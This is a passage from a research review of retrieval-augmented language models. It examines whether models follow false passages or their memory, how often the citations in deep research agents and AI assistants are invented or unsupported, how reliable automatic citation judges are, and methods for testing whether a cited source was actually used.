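The test favored the passages over the models' memory. The prompt told the models to use only the passages, so those that repeated the false claim had followed instructions. Some of the questions were also about recent events that the models may not have known. But the result does show that a strict rule of following the sources permits false answers. Judges with the original passages flagged 84.6% of the answers that simply repeated a false claim, while a reader with only the edited passages would have found no mistake.

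### What decides between the passage and memory

Older studies disagree partly because some used more convincing false passages than others. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, compares a 2021 study, in which models kept their own answer about 47% of the time, with a 2024 study, in which they followed the false text about 96% of the time. The 2021 researchers replaced one name in an existing passage, which could leave other details that fitted only the original. The 2024 researchers used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

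In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found the same tendency in 31 freely downloadable models. Every model followed a false claim, such as that the capital of Poland is London, more often when it appeared in a coherent passage of about 120 tokens than when it was a bare statement. The median increase was 19 percentage points.

Recent commercial models may need much less persuasion. Jeripity Venkata gave five models one false sentence at a time, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it in 99.1% of 450 cases, GPT-5.5 in 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 97.6%. Llama 4 Maverick accepted it less often, sometimes because the claim was absurd. For example, one false sentence named an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

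The strength of the model's memory matters more once it has given its own answer. In a second test, Jeripity Venkata first asked each question without a document, then told the model that a new source contradicted its answer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model switched to the false answer, for subjects with few and with many Wikipedia readers.

| Model | Obscure subjects | Famous subjects |
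|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% |

The number of readers is only a rough guide to what a model has learned. The five models answered between 40% and 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so many of the answers they dropped were already wrong. Fouilhé and colleagues found that models usually kept their remembered answers more often when the subject was common, but not in every case. The effect was absent in Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested. Larger models relied on memory more overall, partly because the smaller ones had learned less. Several of the smaller models could not name the author of any book in the test, even when nothing contradicted them.

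A passage's position has a less predictable effect. *Dynamic Context Selection* found that answers improved when the relevant passages came near the end of the prompt. But *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation* reports that such effects are marginal in realistic conditions and that controlled experiments often exaggerate them.

Fouilhé and colleagues show that changes to a prompt can strongly affect whether a model repeats a false claim or answers from memory. They inserted an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question. This raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93% in one older model, Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by as much as 39 points in some newer models. Starting the sentence the model had to complete with "Of course" also made a large difference. In Qwen3-14B, changes of wording alone moved the reliance on memory by up to 95 points. A result from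 a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat false passages in general.

### Instructions, checks and their costs

Instructions had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. When he told the five models to answer only from the document, they accepted its false claim essentially every time. When he told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 accepted it 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and Gemini 11.8%. Llama still accepted it 50.6% of the time and DeepSeek 70.8%.

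The instruction that keeps a model from adding to its sources therefore also keeps it from correcting them. The opposite instruction has a drawback that this test could not measure, because every document in it was false. GPT-5.5 got 62% of the answers right without a document. If the documents were right 90% of the time, it would make many more mistakes by ignoring them than by following them.

Methods that strengthen the influence of the passage have the same weakness. Shi and colleagues' correction raises the probability of the tokens that depend most on the retrieved text. If the passage contains a wrong date, the method may reinforce that date, as Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*. A model that copied a misprint in the weighbridge passage would copy it more reliably with this correction.

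Telling models to abstain works well when evidence is missing but much less well when it is false. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights on the same questions with different passages. The prompt told them to abstain if the text did not contain enough information. When the passages lacked the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When one passage had been altered to name the wrong person, they answered 41.6%. Across the prompts Setiawan tried, 63% of the answers given with an altered passage repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason about the evidence first made little difference.

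This is expected from the definition of sufficient context, since the altered passage did contain an answer. To detect the error, a system has to compare the passage with something else. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) similarly distinguishes complying with the retrieved text from resolving a conflict, which requires the model to detect the disagreement first.

Setiawan tried a simple check of this kind. The model answered once with the passages and once without them, and the system abstained if the answer without passages was confident and differed from the other. This reduced the share of misleading questions that the models answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. That is a serious drawback because people often use retrieval when they expect the model's memory to be out of date. A second version used a separate program to test whether any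 passage contradicted the model's memory. It kept more of the correct answers but could not help when the memory and the passage contained the same mistake.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes showing both the model's own answer and the passage's, with a confidence for the model's and an explicit estimate of how far to trust the passage. To see why that estimate matters, suppose the model's memory is right 80% of the time, passages from some collection are right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that only the passage is right is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, and the chance that only memory is right is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. The chance that both are wrong in different ways is at most 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. When the two disagree, then, the passage is right about 64% of the time and memory about 29%.

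If passages from the collection are right only half the time, the same calculation gives the passage about a 17% chance of being right and memory about a 67% chance. A hospital or law firm might be able to estimate how reliable its own documents are. This is much harder for a page that a search engine has just found, and the page's fluency is a poor guide.

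## Whether cited sources support the claims attached to them

A retrieved page can be accurate and still be the wrong page to cite for a particular claim. A reader who wants to check a citation can ask four questions, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. Does the link open?
2. Does the source exist? A link can fail because somebody removed the page, or because the model made up the address.
3. Is the source about the same topic as the claim?
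4. Does the source support the claim?

Software can test a link in a moment. To answer the fourth question, a person or another language model has to read the source.

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe an answer that Google's Gemma-4 wrote from research papers. The model wrote that unsupervised fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on plain text, may need additional training by other methods to work best. The passage it cited comes from a real paper and is about fine-tuning, but it only compares fine-tuning with retrieval and never mentions the additional training. None of the other passages in the prompt supported the claim either.

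*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gives an example of a citation to a source unrelated to the claim. A model reported that the efficacy of a Covid vaccine remained at about 91% and gave an identifier from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. The identifier leads to a real ophthalmology study. Anyone who opened the link would see the mistake at once.

### Dead pages and invented addresses

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems cited in answers to 100 research questions. Two of the systems were deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations. When an address failed to open, Rao and colleagues looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted the page as dead if the archive had a copy,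 and the address as invented if it had none.

Between 5% and 18% of a system's addresses failed to open, and between 3% and 13% counted as invented.

| System | Failed to open | Dead page | Invented address |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with search | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
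| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

A dead page suggests that the system searched an out-of-date index, whereas an invented address suggests that the model composed the link itself instead of copying it from a search result. Rao and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 and three other OpenAI models composed links this way. None of the four cited a dead page, although each cited only about 300 to 400 addresses.

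The archive doesn't hold every page, so some of the addresses counted as invented may have belonged to real pages that it never saved. Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, but this error would make the rates too high.

The share of addresses that failed to open also varied by subject. In a larger test with 168,021 addresses, it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reached 17.4% in medicine.

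### Real sources that don't support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) applied the later checks to 14 models. Each model worked as a research agent with web search and wrote cited reports on questions from two existing benchmarks. A program then paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page. A language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence.

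For the eleven commercial models, more than 94% of the links opened and more than 80% of the sources were on topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the claim. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Link opens | On the topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
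| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, measures whether the cited page supports the sentence. A true sentence fails if the page doesn't contain the fact, or if the judge is uncertain. The paper describes 130 questions, but the reported success rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered only 30.

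Onweller and colleagues limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls, mostly searches and page visits. As the models searched more, the sources they cited supported their claims much less often.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, while at least 92% of the links still opened and led to pages on the topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which models with more sources mix up which source contains which fact.

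The counting method may have caused some of the fall. When a passage ends with a citation, the program applies that citation to all uncited sentences before it. If longer searches lead to longer passages between citations, the score would drop even if every citation supported the sentence next to it. This effect is unlikely to account for a fall as large as GPT-5.4's, but it could account for much of Claude's.

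Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, audited the public websites of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini and You.com as they stood on 27 August 2025. They asked 303 questions. Of these, 168 were loaded debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology supplied the other 135. For every statement in an answer, a language model judged which of the listed sources supported it. The measure of interest is

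citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations.

The abstract of *DeepTRACE* reports citation accuracy of 40–80% across deep research systems. The detailed results range from 31.4% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search to 79.1% for GPT-5 in deep research mode, so the system around a model seems to matter a great deal.

A citation can be wrong even when another source in the list supports the claim. In Perplexity's ordinary search mode, only 49.0% of citations were accurate, but 68.4% of the relevant statements had support from at least one source in the list, so many citations must have pointed to the wrong entry.

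These figures are approximate. The judge's decisions had a correlation of 0.62 with human decisions on a sample of 100. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another.

Jeong's audit of biomedical citations produced by language models found few invented sources. Three freely downloadable models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) searched ten biomedical databases for evidence on unsolved questions. Only 0.7% of the 4,863 citations they produced had an identifier that leads nowhere. Jeong then had GLM-5.1 compare the titles and abstracts of 4,649 real sources with the claims attached to them. It rated 15.9% as not supporting the claim at all.

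A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put the figure at 10.6%. The rate also depends heavily on how strict the standard is. The first judge found that 37.4% of the sources fully supported the claim and 46.7% supported part of it, so a reader who insists on full support would reject 62.6% of the citations. Jeong repeated the check on 149 full texts, where some of the missing support might have appeared, and the share with no support was almost the same, at 16.1%.

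Jeong also found the problem in the benchmark's own reference answers, which a language model had written. Nearly all of the identifiers in those answers led to real papers, but about 74% of the roughly 360 citations checked did not support the claims attached to them. A researcher who used those answers to grade other models would have rewarded them for citing the wrong sources.

### Audits of news answers

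The latest large audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). For it, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, including EBU members, had journalists rate answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The analysis covered 2,709 answers from the free versions, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*.

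The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reports that 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

Sourcing problems in this audit include missing and misleading citations as well as unsupported claims, so the 31% isn't comparable with the rates above. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want regulators to act against AI companies. But professional journalists made the judgments, which avoids the weaknesses of automatic judges.

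The audit is more than a year old. EBU (2025) said it hoped to repeat the research regularly, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures.

### Where the errors enter

A deep research system usually divides its work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source systems of this kind, using 20 research questions.

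They compared each agent's sentences only with the material that agent had received, which separates new mistakes from inherited ones. An agent could make a mistake by inventing something, relying on uncited material, or dropping some or all of the citations it should have passed on.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher's mistakes, working from one page | 3.8% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
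| Researcher's mistakes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Orchestrator's mistakes | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Final-report errors that began with the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100.0% |

The agents did well when they condensed a single page. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the searcher's error rate rose from 3.8% when it copied extracts from one page to 62.0% when it summarized several pages together. Unsupported claims seem to arise when agents combine sources.

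AI-Q's researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator, but 84.7% of the errors in the final reports were traced to the orchestrator. One reason is that many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. Another is that the tracing method starts from the finished report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error is counted as the orchestrator's. Fixing the orchestrator alone may therefore remove less than 84.7% of the errors.

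About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were fabrications, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. For TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, fabrications made up 95% of the errors. Its orchestrator often attached a precise, made-up statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) audited the whole process in six agents, including the plans made before searching, and found that early errors carried through to later steps. A faulty plan can spoil a report even if every citation is correct, so a study of citations alone would miss the problem.

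### How far to trust automatic judges

Most of these audits rely on a language model to decide whether a source supports a claim. Let b be the true share of unsupported citations, c the share of those that the judge flags, and w the share of good citations that it wrongly flags. The audit will then report

measured rate = b × c + (1 − b) × w.

Suppose 10% of citations are unsupported. A lenient judge that catches half of them and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones will flag 9.5% of all citations. A strict judge that catches 90% and wrongly flags 20% of the good ones will flag 27%. The lenient judge's total is nearly right only because its two kinds of error happen to almost cancel out, and almost half of the citations it flags are good.

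Goo and colleagues measured this effect with five judges, who all assessed the same answers from four models. The share of citations they judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Part of that range reflects differences between the models, but on any one set of answers, the strictest judge's rate was three to six times the most lenient judge's.

Most of the increase came from strict judges rejecting good citations. On 208 claims that people had labelled, the most lenient judge wrongly rejected 10% of the supported claims and caught 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest wrongly rejected 75% and caught 97%. The judges also disagreed about which citations to flag. For 60% to 80% of the citations that one judge flagged, another judge found support.

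In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer judges on 624 pairs of claims and sources. They started from a cited report on 25 subjects and planted errors in about 60% of the claims. One altered claim describes a Taylor series, a way of approximating functions in calculus, as a finite sum, although the cited textbook defines it as infinite. People reviewed all the correct labels.

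The judges' overall scores on support were too close to separate statistically, but some judges were much stricter than others. Individual judges rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. They were better at catching the planted errors, and rejected about 86% of even the subtlest kinds.

If the judge that Onweller and colleagues used was similarly strict, the support rates they reported are too low. For example, if it rejected 30% of good citations and accepted 5% of bad ones, the 54% measured for Claude Opus 4.6 would correspond to a true rate of about 76%. The correction for ordinary reports may be smaller, because Leung and colleagues made their test deliberately hard. Strictness also can't easily explain why support fell as the agents searched more, because the same method scored every report.

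Human judgments are an imperfect standard too. In a preliminary check of Jeong's results, non-experts flagged fewer citations than the automatic judges did, and agreed with the judges only weakly to moderately. The non-experts may have lacked the knowledge needed to decide whether an abstract supports a medical claim.

### What a guarantee can offer

Goo and colleagues accept that judges are unreliable and try to guarantee that their method catches a minimum share of unsupported citations. It starts with citations that people have labelled as unsupported. The judge scores each one from 0 to 1 for how well the source seems to support the claim. The system then chooses a threshold and flags every new citation that scores at or below it.

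To catch at least 90%, take 99 citations known to be unsupported, sort them from the lowest score to the highest, and set the threshold at the 90th score. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among them. In 90 of those positions, its score is no higher than the threshold, so the chance of catching it is at least 90%. With n labelled citations and an acceptable miss rate of α, the threshold is the score in position

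k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

The argument holds even with a poor judge, which will still catch 90% of bad citations but will also flag many good ones that somebody then has to review. The judge that Goo and colleagues chose flagged about 3% to 6% of the citations from two research systems when the target was 90%.

The guarantee holds only if the new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues set the threshold using easy cases, in which the cited passage was another part of the same paper. They then applied it to claims that people had labelled as unsupported by a passage on the right topic. The threshold meant to catch 90% of these claims caught only 37%, and one meant to catch 98% caught only 61%.

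These harder cases are like the fine-tuning example, where the source passes every check except the last. Setting the threshold with similar cases restores the guarantee, but people have to label those cases and reviewers have to read more good citations. Even then, a 90% guarantee would let through about ten of every hundred unsupported citations, and it doesn't cover whether the claims are true.

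### How far checking has lowered the rates

Defenders of retrieval can point out that the simplest failure, a link that doesn't open, is close to solved. Rao and colleagues gave three models urlhealth, a program that tests links and looks for archived copies, and let them correct their links before finishing. The share of links that failed to open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

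These figures exclude the 10% to 20% of links that the program couldn't classify. Most of those probably work, since 89% of a sample checked in a real browser were live or blocked only to automated visitors. In a separate count in the same paper, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links still had addresses that were probably invented. The smaller GPT-5-nano benefited less because it kept proposing links that the program had already rejected.

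A link checker only tests whether a link works, so a model can pass the check by replacing a dead link with a working one that doesn't support the claim. Rao and colleagues did not test for this.

Improving support has been harder. Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes. In the other, they instructed it not to use information without a citation. The share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to about 70% in both cases. Citation precision, which measures whether the citations given are good, rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction. The reports were otherwise about as good. The five-point gain in adequately cited claims is smaller than the 95% margin of error on each figure, roughly six to eight points, so a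 larger test is needed to confirm it.

Newer systems have improved in some comparisons. EBU and BBC report that 37% of the BBC's sample had significant problems, down from 51% in its earlier study. But newer models were not consistently better in the tests by Onweller and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22.6 points lower on support than Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11.1 points lower than GPT-5.2. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

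An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. The vaccine figure in Jeong's example was roughly right, and the model named the correct trial in its text. Most of AI-Q's final errors were also faults in the citations rather than inventions. Rates of unsupported citations therefore overstate how often these systems confabulate, but they do show how often a reader who follows a citation will fail to find the evidence, whether the claim is true or false.

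Software can repair some of these faults by moving a citation to a better source. In another example from Goo and colleagues, a model wrote that certain attacks help identify leaks of sensitive information, but the passage it cited stated only that some training data may be sensitive. A simple word-matching search found another passage in the prompt that described the attacks, and the judge confirmed that it supported the claim. On questions with a known answer, this kind of search ranked the right passage first 69% of the time. In the research systems' answers, however, most of the correctly flagged claims had no support in any retrieved passage, so moving the citation could not fix them.

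## Whether the model used the source it cites

When software moves a citation to a passage that supports the claim, readers can check the claim against that passage. But the software only compares the claim with the passage, so the new citation doesn't show where the model got the claim. To measure how often models cite a passage that fully supports a claim but wasn't its source, researchers have changed the retrieved text and recorded whether the answer or the citation changed with it.

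### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model received the cited document and the document both supports the statement and influenced it. In their example about the capital of Germany, the model receives document 1, which states that Berlin is the capital, and document 2, which states only that Berlin has the best nightlife.

| How the model reached "Berlin" | Document it cites | Kind of citation |
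|---|---|---|
| It took the answer from document 1 | 1 | Faithful |
| It recalled the answer, then found that document 1 agreed | 1 | Post-rationalized but correct |
| It recalled the answer, then found the word "Berlin" in document 2 | 2 | Post-rationalized and wrong |

A reader who opens document 2 will see that it doesn't support the answer. But nobody can tell the two citations of document 1 apart by reading the answer and its sources.

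Some systems write the whole answer and then search for a source for each statement. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design, because the search has no information about what the model relied on. If the model wrote its answer without any documents, none of the citations can be faithful. If it did receive documents, the search might return one that influenced the answer, but only by luck. A model that adds citations as it writes could in principle cite the sources it used, but it generates citations by probability, like any other token, and nothing in that process guarantees that it will.

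Many authors use "faithfulness" to mean only that the cited source supports the claim. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), for example, reports a citation faithfulness of 0.417 for GPT-5.5 on 47 scientific questions and infers that the model answered mostly from memory when retrieval was poor. This may be right, but the score measures support, so it would also be low if the model had used one passage and cited another.

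### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues derive a simple test from their definition. If someone adds irrelevant text to the prompt and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
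3. They ask the same model the same question with the altered passage in the prompt.
4. They check whether the model now cites the altered passage for the statement.

In one case, Khan and Bhuyan asked Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him that describes the role. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the", which don't name the role, to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

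Wallat and colleagues first ran the test in 2024 on Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to work with retrieved documents. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, in 55% when the model had already cited the passage for something else, and in 12% when the passage was a random document.

Their abstract states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, and later papers repeat this. But 57% is the share of planted passages that the model cited, in the condition where it cited them most often, so it can't be the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. It also covers only cases where the original statement reappeared in the new answer, which were 63% to 70% of the total. If all the other cases counted as ones where the model didn't cite the planted passage, the figure would be between 36%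 and 40%. Command R+ could also cite several documents for one phrase, so in some cases it may have added the altered passage and kept the original citation.

Khan and Bhuyan's version avoids these problems. They told the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation, and they scored every case, whether or not the planted words reappeared. They also added a control, in which the model receives the same prompt without the planted words. The effect of planting is then

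effect = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them.

When the altered passage is one of the original five and the model had not cited it for the statement, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model repeats its original answer and citation because it always chose the most probable token.

The table gives the effect as a percentage of claims. The three search agents all started as the same Qwen model and were then trained further, with a reward mainly for correct final answers.

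| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents improved on the original model. The design had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about seven percentage points, so it probably would have detected a large improvement but could have missed a small one. R-Search was slightly worse on all four sets, but the difference was statistically clear only on RAGTruth. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since the reward did not depend on which passage the agent cited.

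The agents might behave differently in normal use. Khan and Bhuyan gave them five fixed passages so that all the models would have the same evidence, but the agents had learned to run their own searches. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

The control matters most when the researchers plant words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan picked these passages because the model cited them, so the control rate was 100%. After planting, the model cited them somewhere in its answer less often, in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the control, those rates would look like widespread post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, the effect was between 10.6% and 19.7%.

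A citation that moves shows that the model can choose citations by matching words, but not that its original answer came from memory. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article and then used a crude match to find a passage to cite. A citation that stays in place doesn't show that the model relied on the passage either, because a model answering from memory may match meanings well enough to find the right passage both times.

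Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more innocent explanation, which is that the prompt told the model to use only the passages, and after planting, the altered passage did contain the words of the claim. They did not check by hand how often this explanation was plausible. Their result of roughly one in seven on Wikipedia questions is therefore best understood as how often planting four words was enough to redirect a citation.

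### Changing the evidence

Changing a fact in the source tests reliance more directly. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value in the passages, such as a date, with a false one and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the new value, and from memory if it repeated the old one.

Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest model (0.5 billion weights) to 13.3% in the largest (14 billion). In Llama-3.1-8B it was 15.7%. The four models with at least 3 billion weights cited sources for 89–100% of their claims from memory, about as often as for their other claims. Every passage that had contained the old value now contained the new one, so these citations could not support the claims.

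An earlier version of the test had a flaw much like the one Khan and Bhuyan found. It changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the old value in a title. Correcting the flaw roughly halved the measured rates.

The rates also depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the share of answers from memory was 4.6% when the date was off by two to five years, 8.2% when it was off by 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200 years. The same original answer could therefore count as coming from the passages after a small change and from memory after a large one. The test measures which source the model follows when memory and passage conflict. But in the original prompt they may have agreed, and the model could have used either or both.

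It isn't clear that the rise with size continues in larger models. When Jeripity Venkata gave recent commercial models a single false sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accepted it in more than 98% of cases. In about a quarter of its records, the 14-billion-weight Qwen model gave the passage's value but also stated the other value and wrote that the source seemed wrong.

Abbas and colleagues found that automatic checks of whether a source supports a claim could not distinguish claims the model made from memory from its other claims. They attribute this to the model choosing a citation that agrees with what it has written. That would explain the failure on ordinary answers, but in this test the cited passages contradicted the remembered values, and a careful reader would have seen that the dates differed. The result therefore mostly shows that these checkers are poor at spotting a changed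 date. The Berlin example is a better argument that checking support can't establish whether the model used a source, because the same document supports the claim either way.

### Removing the evidence

In context ablation, researchers remove part of the retrieved text and measure how much less likely the model's answer becomes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use it to look for the sources that caused a statement, as distinct from the sources that support it. With x for the request, y for the answer, D for all the retrieved text and E for the part removed,

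drop(E) = log p(y | x, D) − log p(y | x, D without E).

The answer y stays fixed, and the model only assigns a new probability to the same words. If removing a passage lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the log probability drops by log 4, or about 1.39. If the model learned in training that Berlin is the capital, removing document 1 might lower the probability only from 0.98 to 0.95, which is a drop of about 0.03 in log probability.

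This can help a developer find where an error came from, which a check of support can't always do. If a model misreads a passage, there may be no source that supports its claim, but removing the misread passage should still cause a large drop.

Testing every sentence separately takes one run of the model per sentence. ContextCite instead removes random groups of sentences and uses the results to estimate a weight for each sentence. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

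Random groups also help when sources overlap. If two passages both give the year the weighbridge opened, removing either one will hardly change the answer, so each seems unimportant. But some random groups will leave out both. Jain and Vedam (2026) found in *CUE-R* that the effects of two passages may not add up. They tested Qwen-3 8B and GPT-5.2 on questions that need several facts, and removing both supporting passages did far more harm than removing either one.

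Memory causes a similar problem that no choice of groups can solve. A small drop shows that the model could have produced the answer without the passage, but the model may still have used it, just as a person who already knows a date may copy it from the page in front of them.

Abbas and colleagues tested how well ablation identifies the claims they had labelled as coming from memory. Removing one passage at a time gave scores between 0.541 and 0.667, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method averaged about 0.79 by comparing the model's probabilities with and without all the retrieved text, at the token where the values differed.

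Even a detector with a score of 0.79 is too weak to act on, because claims from memory are uncommon. It might catch 70% of them and wrongly flag 27% of the rest. If 80 of 1,000 claims came from memory, it would correctly flag 56 and wrongly flag about 248, so fewer than one flag in five would be right. Abbas and colleagues conclude that their detector measures what the model had learned, not what it used.

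### How a model chooses a citation

The same text can come from different processes, so in *How Do LLMs Cite?* van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for the process that produces citations. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document in the prompt, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other, a method called activation patching, and measured how much the model's behaviour changed.

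The behaviour they measured was the model's preference, after the answer, for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop. Their score is

score = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated),

where each term is the strength of that preference. If the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the unrelated one, and copying some values into the unrelated run raises it to 1, the score is 3/6, or 0.5. Those values would account for half of the difference.

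No single part of the model controlled citing. Disrupting one component could remove more than 60% of the preference for a citation, but restoring one component typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that several conditions must hold at once. One important signal appears where the question names Uganda, and seems to mark that the document named Uganda too. The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than they would have expected if the model cited a document because it took the answer from it.

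They conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names, and that the process that determines whether it cites may run alongside the one that produces the answer. This would explain how a model could cite the document about Berlin's nightlife. It also fits the planting results, although there the passage matched the answer rather than the question.

The evidence for this is still thin. The unrelated document differed from the relevant one in both the country and the capital, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model is matching a name or recognizing that a document contains the answer. A document about Uganda that leaves out its capital would be a better test. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't yet show that the two processes are separate.

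They showed that the components they found affect citing. Strengthening these components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations on simple questions with one document. Weakening some of them by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. But on harder questions with several documents, strengthening them by 20% raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%. The components seem to have much more effect on whether the model cites than on which document it chooses.

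### When support is enough

One could object that none of this matters to a reader, because people often write down a fact from memory and look up a reference afterwards, and nobody minds if the reference is good.

When a reader checks a single claim, it seems to be enough that the cited source supports it. Showing that the model relied on the source would be a poor substitute, because a model can rely on a passage and misread it. But support is not enough in at least three situations.

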